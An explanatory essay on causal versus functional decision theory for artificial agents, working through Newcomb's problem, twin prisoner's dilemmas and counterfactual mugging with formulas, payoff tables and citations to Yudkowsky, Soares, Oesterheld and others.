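# Causal or functional decision theory: which should be built into advanced agents?

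## What are the two theories, and why would designers have to choose?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer rival that grew out of timeless decision theory (TDT), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). An agent that follows TDT or FDT chooses as if it were settling the output of its own decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or somebody predicts it. In most ordinary choices, the theories pick the same act. They differ when others can predict or copy the agent. Software is much easier to predict and copy than a person is, so a philosophers' puzzle from the 1960s has become a problem for people who design artificial agents.

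### Expected utility

Both theories treat a choice under uncertainty as a sort of bet. An act's result depends on facts the agent doesn't know, which decision theorists call states of the world. For each state, the agent puts a number on how good the result would be (its utility) and multiplies it by the state's probability. The sum of these products is the act's expected utility, and a rational agent takes the act with the highest expected utility.

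Utility need not rise in proportion to money. In *Decision Theory FAQ*, lukeprog and crazy88 (2013), two writers on the forum LessWrong, imagine somebody with no money who can have either $1 million for certain or an even chance of $3 million or nothing. The gamble is worth more on average, at $1.5 million, but the first million may matter much more to a poor person than the next two. If $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1,000 and $3 million has 1,500, then the certain $1 million has an expected utility of 1,000 and the gamble has 750.

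An act can also change the probabilities of the outcomes. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying only means less fun, whether she is going to pass or fail, so she shouldn't study. She forgets that studying makes a pass more likely. Suppose she has a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and 20 percent if she doesn't, and the utilities are 1 for a pass without fun, −8 for a fail without fun, 5 for a pass with fun and −2 for a fail with fun. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying −0.6. For each act she needs the probability of a pass *if* she does that act, and decision theorists disagree about what the "if" means.

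### Newcomb's problem

A predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes before an agent. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box, which is called one-boxing, or take both, which is called two-boxing. The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, or left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now will change the contents. The agent knows all of this.

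| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised this problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick had put it to a large number of people. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly on what it was, and many thought the other half was "just being silly". Fifty years of argument have not settled it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 percent favoured taking two boxes and 31.2 percent favoured taking one.

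Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice the agent makes, and suppose for simplicity that each dollar is worth one unit of utility. One way to read the "if" is as ordinary conditional probability. Given that the agent takes one box, the chance that the box is full is 0.99. Given that the agent takes both, it is 0.01. The sums are then:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

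Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor could be much less accurate than this. If its accuracy is q, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q. These are equal at q = 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss, and by this calculation any higher accuracy favours taking one box. The threshold is so low because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. With $500,000 in the clear box, the predictor would have to be right more than 75 percent of the time.

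The causal reading of "if" gives a different result. Taking a box can't change what is in it, so the chance p that the opaque box is full stays the same whichever act the agent is weighing:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two boxes come out $1,000 ahead for every value of p. The agent doesn't need to know p, or how reliable the predictor is.

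Defenders of two-boxing can reach the same conclusion without probabilities, using what decision theorists call dominance. An act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so two-boxing dominates. The student's reasoning about her exam also had this form, and it failed because her act affected the state. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the act doesn't affect the state. CDT's defenders hold that Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because the predictor acted before the agent chose.

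Schwarz illustrates the argument with a version of the case in which a friend can see into the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the agent better off. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows the advice in advance, so it seems odd to ignore it merely because the friend isn't there.

Schwarz also sets an exercise in which an agent that goes by conditional probabilities pays a large sum to avoid free information, which is a strange result for a rule of rational choice. He plays the game in pounds, with a predictor the agent trusts to be right 95 percent of the time. The predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000. If the agent saw the contents, it would take both boxes, because taking one would no longer be evidence about what the box contains. But being about to take both is evidence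 that the box is empty, so the prospect of looking is worth only £51,000. Not looking and taking one box is worth £950,000, or £850,000 after the payment, so the agent pays.

### The formulas

The conditional way of counting belongs to evidential decision theory (EDT), which tells an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility, where the probability of each state is its probability given that the agent does the act. Put loosely, the agent picks the act it would be gladdest to learn it had done. In symbols, for an act A:

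EDT: value of A = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

CDT: value of A = Σ P(A > S) × u(A & S)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the states S", and u(A & S) is the utility of doing A when S is the case. P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A, which is P(S & A) divided by P(A). The expression A > S stands for the sentence "if the agent were to do A, S would be the case", and CDT uses the probability of that sentence. In Newcomb's problem, the probability of "if the agent were to take one box, the box would be full" is p, the chance that the box is full, because taking one box doesn't affect whether it is full.

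Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and influence with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the second, but it doesn't cause the second to land heads. Links of this kind between an act and a state of the world matter to a decision under evidential decision theory (EDT) but not under causal decision theory (CDT).

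CDT comes in several versions. The one above goes back to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. It has difficulty with acts such as tossing a coin, where there may be no fact about which side would have come up. Lewis avoided this in 1981 by writing the value of A as Σ P(K) × u(A & K), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present act. Writers on AI often prefer the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, writes E[R | a] for the expected reward in the evidential sense and E[R | do(a)] for the causal one. The "do" means that the act is set to a from outside the causal model, so that its normal causes no longer affect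 it. In Newcomb's problem, all these versions of CDT recommend taking both boxes.

Since EDT already takes one box, a designer who likes that answer might wonder why anyone needed a further theory. The usual reason is a family of medical cases, of which Yudkowsky gives a clean example. Most people who chew gum turn out to carry a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses, and the gene also makes people want to chew gum. The gum itself protects the throat:

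| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Everyone does better to chew gum. But chewing is evidence of having the gene, so an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) seems bound to avoid it. Some evidentialists reply that the agent can already feel its craving for gum, so chewing gives it no further evidence about the gene. As lukeprog and crazy88 point out, that defence leads to two-boxing in some versions of Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't help anyone who chose EDT to win the million. Yudkowsky wanted a theory under which the agent both chews gum and takes one box.

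TDT still evaluates choices by their causal effects, but the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation it carries out. A predictor who works through the same computation must therefore get the same output. FDT, which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, has the agent ask which output of its decision function would have the best result. Both kinds of agent take one box in Newcomb's problem.

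### Why software meets these cases more often

A person can go through life without meeting anything like Newcomb's predictor. Oesterheld, who thinks the subject matters for AI, grants that the choice between decision theories probably makes no difference in most situations. Philosophers have more realistic examples, such as two prisoners who think very much alike. But nobody can predict a stranger's choices by examining her brain, or save her mental state to a disk and run it again.

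Both are possible with software, and Yudkowsky uses this to describe a Newcomb predictor that would work. His agent, Andy, is a mind on a computer, perhaps a scanned human one. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy together with his simulated surroundings. They run the copy, play it a recording saying that the opaque box is already full or already empty, and see which choice it makes. They then fill the real box or leave it empty accordingly. At 8 a.m. the original Andy, who has heard the same recording, makes his own choice. Unless the hardware fails, he and the copy must choose the same way, just as two working calculators must give the same answer to 678 × 987. Yet the box is already full or empty before Andy chooses, which is the fact two-boxers rely on.

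The predictor does not need an exact copy. It could run Andy many times in rooms with walls of different colours, find that he takes one box in 999 runs out of 1,000, and forecast his behaviour in a room it had not tried. It could also find a shortcut, as the schoolboy Gauss did when he summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. With the standard prizes, evidential decision theory favours taking one box even if the predictor is right only 51 percent of the time, so rough knowledge of how an agent works may be enough.

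An agent's developers often know best how it works. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other has done. In their version, each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent takes the chance p that the other side cooperates as given. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. But if the other side's move matches the agent's 90 percent of the time, the expected payoff conditional on cooperating is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and conditional on defecting it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

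An agent playing against an exact copy of itself makes the same choice as the copy. Two identical CDT agents both defect and get 1 each, in a game where two identical cooperators get 2 each. Oesterheld notes that any successful program exists in many copies, and that it is easy to set up a prisoner's dilemma between two of them. In 2019, he thought that copies of existing systems might interact only in pre-programmed ways. He expected later systems to decide more freely, and the theory of such cases to become practically important in the longer term.

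Decision theorists call all of these Newcomb-like problems, meaning that something the agent cannot causally affect depends on a prediction or a copy of its choice. The arguments above show that such problems are easy to create for software, but not how often a working system will run into one. The choice of theory matters less to a designer who expects them to be rare.

### The dilemma

A designer who writes an agent by hand can't leave the choice of theory open, because a program that ranks its options by expected utility needs a procedure for working out what would happen if it took each one. Soares and Fallenstein stress how odd this is for a deterministic program, which will in fact take only one of its options. Somebody has to specify what the world would be like if the program took the others, and CDT and FDT are competing specifications. The program can't get the answer from its own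 source code because, as the LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* observes, the question is what that code should be.

When one-boxers point to their winnings, CDT's defenders reply that the predictor rewards a type of agent and that two-boxing is still the better decision. Lukeprog and crazy88 make the choice of theory depend on whether this reply is compelling. If it is, they conclude, "we" should be trying to develop a decision theory that takes both boxes. If it is not, we should be developing one that takes one box, and TDT "or something like it" is the most promising candidate. In the discussion of an earlier draft, *Decision theory and “winning”*, crazy88 explained that the passage was meant to report what many decision theorists think, not to defend their views, so it would be unfair to treat the dilemma as either writer's own position.

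Their wording is about which theory to develop. For a designer of agents it becomes:

- If the case for taking both boxes is compelling, build an agent that takes both, such as a CDT agent.
- If it is not compelling, build an agent that takes one box, such as a TDT or FDT agent.

Moving from theories to agents adds the assumption that the right theory of rational choice is also the right one to install in a machine. Oesterheld warns that these may differ, partly because agents following CDT or EDT would, if they could, change themselves to follow a slightly different rule.

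The dilemma leaves open whether each of its conditionals holds. Someone might be certain that two-boxing is rational and still hesitate to build a two-boxer, because a designer usually acts before any predictor has examined the agent. Both options also have drawbacks. A CDT agent gets $1,000 where others get a million, and it defects against its own copies. A TDT or FDT agent gives up $1,000 it can see in a clear box, and its designers have to explain what it would mean for a fixed computation to have a different output from the one it has.

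The two branches may not cover all the options. EDT takes one box without being TDT or FDT. Lukeprog and crazy88 themselves mention benchmark theory, which scores an act by comparing how well off it leaves the agent with how well off the agent could have been. A benchmark agent takes both boxes without following CDT.

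## How does a timeless or functional agent arrive at one box?

A TDT or FDT agent compares expected utilities, as a CDT agent does, and it doesn't believe that its choice reaches back in time to fill the box. It takes one box because, when it imagines choosing differently, it imagines a different result for the calculation that controls its body, where a CDT agent imagines its body making a different movement. The same calculation may also have run somewhere else. Yudkowsky made this idea more precise by adding a new kind of node to the causal diagrams that scientists already use.

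### The causal agent's diagram

In a causal diagram, each node stands for something that can vary, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Judea Pearl, who introduced the "do" notation, showed how to use these diagrams to predict the results of an intervention. Wet pavement is normally evidence of rain, but not when an experimenter has wet it with a hose, because the hose has replaced the usual causes. To calculate what wetting the pavement will do, she erases the arrows that lead into "wet pavement", sets that node to "wet", and recalculates only what lies downstream of it, such as whether people slip, so the probability of rain stays the same.

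For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a CDT agent a diagram with these arrows:

- predisposition → act
- predisposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box
- act and contents → payoff

The agent's predisposition explains why predictions match acts. But a CDT agent treats its own act as an intervention. To evaluate one-boxing, it erases the arrow from the predisposition to the act, sets the act to "one box" and follows the arrows forward, which lead only to the payoff. The probability that the box is full stays the same, so the agent calculates that two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

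### A node for the calculation

Yudkowsky argues that diagrams of this kind leave something out, using the example of two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both are about to display the result of 678 × 987 at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them in time. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor but hasn't done the multiplication. A trustworthy source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she thinks each is equally likely.

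Under the usual rules for causal diagrams, once an observer knows the complete starting state of two systems that don't affect each other, her remaining uncertainty about one should be independent of her uncertainty about the other. She would then have to assign a 25 percent probability to Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. A sensible person wouldn't bet that way. She might pay $1 for a ticket worth $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, and $1 for a similar ticket on Neptune showing 669,168, but she wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket worth $100 if both happen.

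Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. He calls this the "Platonic" output, though he denies that numbers exist somewhere and physically act on calculators. The node represents the observer's uncertainty about what follows from facts she already has, so she wouldn't need it if she knew every logical consequence of her beliefs.

He then treats an agent's decision as the output of a calculation too. For Andy, whom the experimenters copy at 7 a.m. and who makes his own choice at 8 a.m., the timeless diagram has these arrows:

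- Andy at 7 a.m. → the copy's choice, and Andy's choice at 8 a.m.
- output of Andy's decision computation → the copy's choice, and Andy's choice at 8 a.m.
- the copy's choice → contents of the opaque box
- contents and Andy's choice at 8 a.m. → payoff

Someone could accept this diagram as a description and still reject TDT. An onlooker who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Andy will take one box should also think there is a 60 percent chance that the box is full, and CDT's defenders make the same forecast. Yudkowsky imagines one of them, Bob, who has watched a thousand games and easily predicts the contents of the box from the player's choice. When Bob plays, he cuts his own act off from its causes and treats the contents as independent of it. Yudkowsky finds this inelegant because Bob uses one diagram for everybody else and a different one for himself. He also objects that Bob is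 imagining two faithful runs of the same computation with different results, which Bob knows is impossible.

Bob can answer that predicting a choice and making one are different tasks, and that he makes the cut only to choose. Experiments won't settle the matter. As Yudkowsky admits, evidential, causal and timeless theorists all correctly predict what follows from the act an agent performs. They disagree about what would have followed from the acts it didn't perform, which nobody can observe.

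### The timeless procedure

The 2010 paper describes the procedure in words and puts off a formal algorithm. Yudkowsky had already sketched a formula in a 2009 forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, where he summed up the theory as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". An agent that follows it goes through these steps:

1. It draws a diagram that includes a node for the output of the decision computation it is now carrying out.
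2. It updates the diagram on what it knows about its own starting state and its situation.
3. For each possible output, it sets the node to that output and recalculates everything downstream, including any copies or simulations of itself.
4. It adds up the expected utility in each case and returns the output with the highest total.

In the notation used for CDT and EDT above, the value of an output A is:

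TDT: value of A = Σ P(this computation yields A > O) × u(O)

The sum runs over outcomes O. As before, > means "if this were so, that would be so", but the "if" clause is now about the result of a computation, whereas in CDT it is "if the agent were to do A".

When Andy sets the node to "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters fill the opaque box, and at 8 a.m. Andy takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. When he sets it to "both boxes", the copy takes both, the experimenters leave the opaque box empty, and Andy gets $1,000. The computation therefore returns "one box", both in the copy and in Andy.

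Many predictors would not run an exact copy of Andy's computation. For a predictor who is right 999 times in 1,000, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction and attaches that probability to it. The expected payoff is then $999,000 for one-boxing and $2,000 for two-boxing. He calls his reasons for drawing the arrow this way "somewhat ad-hoc". Causal diagrams represent unreliable physical mechanisms well, but he doubts that they suit the relation between a computation and an approximation of it that takes less computing.

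A TDT agent imagines impossible things too. Andy is deterministic, so every output he considers is impossible except the one his computation gives. Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that a timeless agent doesn't yet know which of its imagined outputs are impossible, whereas Bob can see the contradiction in his scenario while he is imagining it. This defence requires the agent to remain at least slightly unsure what it will do. There is also still no general definition of what it means to intervene on a computation.

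The gum case shows how this differs from going by the evidence. Yudkowsky supposes that the gene affects people's throats and also determines which of two decision computations they run. People with the gene run the one that outputs "chew", which is why chewing is evidence of having the gene. But no arrow leads from the output of either computation to the gene. A timeless agent therefore assigns the same probability to having the gene whichever output it imagines. Whatever that probability is, chewing lowers the risk of death by 3 to 10 percentage points, so the agent chews. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow does lead from the agent's computation, through the prediction, to the contents of the box. The timeless agent can therefore chew the gum and take one box without changing its rule.

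### The functional formula

Yudkowsky and Soares rebuilt the theory around a relation they call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 must both show 7,336, though neither display causes the other. This would be true even if different species had built them on opposite sides of the universe.

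Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if it had shown something else. A coincidence is not subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one. A Newcomb predictor resembles a second calculator doing the same calculation, because she uses a model of the agent to work out what it will do. A gene that makes people chew gum doesn't model the agent or work out its choice.

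The formulas for the two theories are close enough to set side by side:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

In both formulas, argmaxₐ means the available action a that makes the expression after it as large as possible. E is an expected value, and V is the utility of the outcome. P contains the agent's probabilities, G is the diagram of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. In the CDT formula, ACT is the agent's physical act and OBS is its observation.

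The expression FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲), with the underlined letters, names a node inside the agent's own model. The node stands for the output of the FDT procedure for these probabilities, this diagram and this observation. The same expression without underlining, on the left of the formula, is the action the agent takes. The formula therefore refers to itself, which looks circular. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent can have a node for the answer without knowing the answer, and that a theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to build data structures that accurately represent themselves.

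The CDT and FDT formulas differ in two ways. A CDT agent intervenes on its act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function. Also, after seeing x, a CDT agent throws out every possibility in which it would have seen something else, while an FDT agent keeps those possibilities and uses x to pick which node to intervene on. The second difference has no effect in the standard Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses, but it matters a great deal in some other cases.

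If the agent's act causes everything that varies with it, the two formulas and EDT all recommend the same action. An agent that meets only such cases would behave the same way whichever of the three its designer chose.

### Newcomb's problem, step by step

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an FDT agent named Fiona faces a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. Her diagram has arrows from the FDT node to both her act and the prediction.

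She first sets the node to "one box". She then certainly takes one box, and the box is full with probability 0.99, so her expected payoff is $990,000. Next she sets the node to "two boxes". She then certainly takes both, and the box is full with probability 0.01, so her expected payoff is $11,000.

The procedure returns "one box", so Fiona takes just one. A competent predictor can follow the same steps in advance and will therefore almost always fill that box.

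The totals are the same as for an EDT agent, because in this problem all the correlation between act and prediction comes from the predictor's model of the agent. Fiona counts that correlation only because her diagram has an arrow for it, whereas an EDT agent would count it wherever it came from.

Fiona can work out what would happen if she took both boxes only by imagining that the FDT procedure returns "two boxes" on her exact inputs. The predictor's forecast depends on what that procedure returns, so in the scenario she imagines, the opaque box is probably empty. A common objection is that she should change her mind at the last moment and take the extra $1,000, since by the end of her deliberation she is nearly certain that she will take one box, and so about 99 percent certain that the opaque box is full. But she doesn't use that confidence when she compares the two options.

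A functional agent also rejects the dominance argument for two-boxing, because it asks her to hold the prediction fixed while her act changes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking what would happen if a working calculator showed 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum remained 7,336. They argue that each decision theory has its own notion of dominance, depending on what it lets vary with the choice, so dominance can't be a neutral test between theories. This means dominance can't independently prove causal decision theory, but it doesn't refute a causal theorist who holds the prediction fixed because the agent has no physical influence on it, since that reason doesn't depend on dominance.

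### The twin

The predictor can drop out of the story altogether. In the Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Each must cooperate or defect, and the agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
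| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the same four sums as in Newcomb's problem, where a forecast of one-boxing plays the role of the twin's cooperation. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

A CDT agent defects, because defecting pays her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each of them leaves with $1,000.

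An FDT agent compares two possible outputs of her decision function, "cooperate" and "defect". Her twin computes the same function, so if the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it is "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates, and she doesn't need to care about her twin to do so, because she compares only her own payoffs. She would defect against an opponent whose move doesn't depend on anything like her decision function. The FDT node then has no arrow to the opponent's move, so she defects for the same reason as a CDT agent.

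Yudkowsky and Soares extend the reasoning to a group. Ten agents can each spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all know that they all follow CDT, each votes only if she already expects the other nine to. Ten FDT agents who know that they reason alike all vote, and each gains $999,000.

Real opponents are seldom exact twins. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) let the twin's algorithm be only a close approximation of the agent's, and they acknowledge that a full statement of FDT needs to include a criterion for when two algorithms are similar enough. The philosopher Nick Beckstead raised the practical side of this in a conversation that Rob Bensinger, a participant, later posted as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed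 FDT, and OP is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Beckstead asked how many extra votes his candidate would get if he decided to vote. Abram Demski, then at MIRI, replied that he would ask how strongly other people's decisions correlate with his, and how much that correlation changes if he ignores some of what he knows. He added that very few voters are similar to someone who votes because of such theories, so that person should mostly act as if only their own vote were at stake.

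Two instances of one program can be identical, but two agents from different developers may have similar designs and different training. FDT as published has no rule for how far one such agent's output should vary with the other's.

### Counterfactual mugging

TDT, UDT and FDT all take one box in Newcomb's problem, but they don't all agree on a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a large reward, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The agent knows all this, the coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

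Suppose that the reward is $10,000 and that the predictor is never wrong. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and being an agent that refuses is worth nothing. After tails, paying simply costs $100.

A CDT agent refuses because the toss is over and paying can't bring the reward. A TDT agent also refuses, even though it knows that the predictor's forecast depends on its own computation. In step 2 of the procedure, the agent updated on the coin landing tails, so it now assigns heads zero probability. When it sets its output to "pay", the forecast changes as well, but a favourable forecast earns money only after heads. The agent therefore compares −$100 with $0 and keeps its money.

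UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in his 2009 LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, avoids this because the agent doesn't update before it chooses. It looks for the best policy, a full plan of what to do for each thing it might observe, using the probabilities it had before observing anything. Paying after tails has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of $0, so the agent adopts the policy of paying and follows it even when it can see that the coin has landed tails.

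In the introduction to the *MIRI/OP exchange*, Bensinger says that FDT and UDT superseded TDT because TDT fails on dilemmas like this one. Whether refusing is a failure depends on when one judges it. An agent that has lost its only toss is $100 better off if it refuses. But before the toss, by its own calculation, a TDT agent should be willing to spend up to $4,950 to bind itself to pay. This wish to bind itself in advance makes TDT an awkward choice for software that might be able to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated the problem in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, where he claimed that TDT would solve 95 percent of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature and noted that Dai and Vladimir Nesov might have solved one of TDT's remaining open problems with their updateless theory.

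### Is functional decision theory updateless?

Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's UDT and a successor to Yudkowsky's TDT, and they credit mostly unpublished discussions for its development. They also name philosophers who had proposed related ideas, including Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier. The theory had developed largely on internet forums. Their paper on it began as a conference paper, and a version appeared in 2020 in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the main journals of academic philosophy, with Levinstein as first author.

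The new name was partly a matter of presentation. According to Bensinger, "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on and had come to mean several different things. Soares also recalled a disagreement with Dai, who didn't endorse interventions on causal-style graphs and hoped for a method closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on a logical fact such as "my procedure returns A". Soares believed this was one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper.

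People close to FDT have disagreed about whether it is updateless. In the *MIRI/OP exchange*, Demski described FDT as a framework that may or may not be updateless, and said that the version that updates is "basically TDT". Bensinger replied that the name was never meant to cover TDT. He thought the paper was meant to present FDT as updateless while staying neutral on how an agent should construct its "what if" scenarios, but that it left out many of the details to make the idea easier for philosophers to follow.

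The formula is already close to UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if she forecasts that the agent will take that box alone on seeing it full. Fiona sees $1,000,000 in the large box. A CDT or EDT agent in her place would compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes.

Fiona intervenes on the node for "what FDT returns on seeing a full box", and she doesn't rule out scenarios in which she would have seen an empty one. If the node is "one box", the predictor fills the box 99 percent of the time. In the remaining 1 percent, Fiona finds it empty and takes both boxes for $1,000, so her expected payoff is $990,010. If the node is "two boxes", she finds a full box only 1 percent of the time, and her expected payoff is $11,000. So when she sees the million, she leaves the $1,000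 behind, a choice that many critics find absurd.

The formula in the 2017 paper can also be applied to counterfactual mugging, which is not among the paper's dilemmas. If P holds the agent's probabilities from before the toss and x is the news that the coin landed tails, FDT values paying at $4,950 and refusing at $0, so the agent pays. If P already includes the news, heads has probability zero and the agent refuses, as a TDT agent would. The agent's choice therefore depends on how the designer divides its knowledge between P and x.

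The published formula is also narrower than UDT in that it selects an action for the current observation, while UDT selects a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that they prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only when several agents are involved. Suppose two copies of an agent see different numbers, 1 and 2, and both win a prize only if one says "left" and the other says "right". An agent deciding what to say on seeing 1 has to guess what it would say on seeing 2, and the same reasoning might lead it to say "left" both times. An agent that chooses a whole policy can adopt "left for 1, right for 2".

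The main differences are these:

| | What the agent selects | How it treats what it has observed | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | A physical act | Updates on it | Refuses |
| TDT | The output of its computation | Updates on it | Refuses |
| UDT | A policy | Judges policies by its earlier probabilities | Pays |
| FDT as published | The output of its decision function for the present observation | Uses it to choose where to intervene | Pays, if P leaves out the result of the toss |

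Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher in the conversation, separated three questions that these theories tend to conflate. The first, which he thought the FDT paper was mostly about, is whether an agent should think of itself as a physical object or as an algorithm. The second is whether the agent should be updateless, and the third is whether it should construct its alternatives by causal-style intervention or by conditioning. Demski reported near-agreement among people who had thought hard about the subject that an agent controls the choices of others sufficiently like it, but he considered the other two questions still under debate.

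Demski also raised the basic problem of which earlier probabilities an updateless agent should use. In counterfactual mugging the answer seems obvious, because the story has a clear moment before the toss. A working system may have no such moment, and Demski wondered whether a realistic agent has a prior at all, or only a series of partly coherent states of belief. Whoever builds an updateless agent still has to choose a starting point, and the agent will keep honouring bets that looked good from that point, including bets it already knows it has lost.

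## If taking both boxes is rational, should we build an agent that takes both?

Even if taking both boxes is rational, we usually shouldn't build an agent that does so, and a designer can accept this without giving up causal decision theory (CDT). She normally finishes the agent before any predictor examines it, so her choice of design helps to cause the prediction. CDT then recommends building an agent that takes one box. It recommends building one that takes both only in narrower circumstances, for example when the predictor made its forecast earlier by studying the designer. This doesn't show that taking both boxes is a mistake. There is a respectable case for it, though philosophers are far from agreeing.

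### How compelling is the case for two boxes?

Professional philosophers lean modestly towards two-boxing. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31 percent favoured two boxes, 21 percent favoured one, and 47 percent gave some other answer, so two-boxers were about 60 percent of those who took a side. In the 2020 survey, the share who took a side rose to about 70 percent, but they were no closer to agreement, with about 56 percent of them favouring two boxes.

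One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Both sides know beforehand that one-boxers will win far more on average. Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, replied that the predictor rewards irrationality. Nearly every two-boxer had to choose between $1,000 and nothing and took the $1,000, while nearly every one-boxer could have had $1,001,000 and settled for $1,000,000. If the two groups had faced the same boxes, the two-boxers would have won more.

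This reply treats the contents of the opaque box as a matter of luck. One-boxers object that this is an odd sort of luck, because the predictor filled the box according to how the agent would choose. But a reward for a way of thinking doesn't always show that the thinking is rational. If a billionaire paid $1,000,000 to everyone who sincerely believed that the Earth was flat, their belief would still be false.

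Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) answer that the billionaire's prize is unfair. They call a problem fair if the payoff depends on what agents do or would do, not on how they decide. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, since the predictor pays one-boxers whatever their reasons. The two prizes do differ in this way, but a causal theorist can still insist that an act deserves credit only for the winnings it causes.

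*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Radford Neal (2026), describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor estimates what share of a population takes one box. If the share is more than half, the predictor fills the opaque box for every player, and otherwise leaves it empty for every player. The players know only that the share is either 80 percent or 20 percent. A player who considers herself typical should treat her own choice as evidence of what most people do. If she takes one box, she should be 80 percent confident that most people do the same, and so that her opaque box is full. Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore recommends taking one box. But two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the argument that one-boxers end up richer does not apply here.

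This is a good argument against treating every correlation as a reason to act, but it doesn't settle the original problem, where the predictor forecasts each player's choice separately and one-boxers do end up richer.

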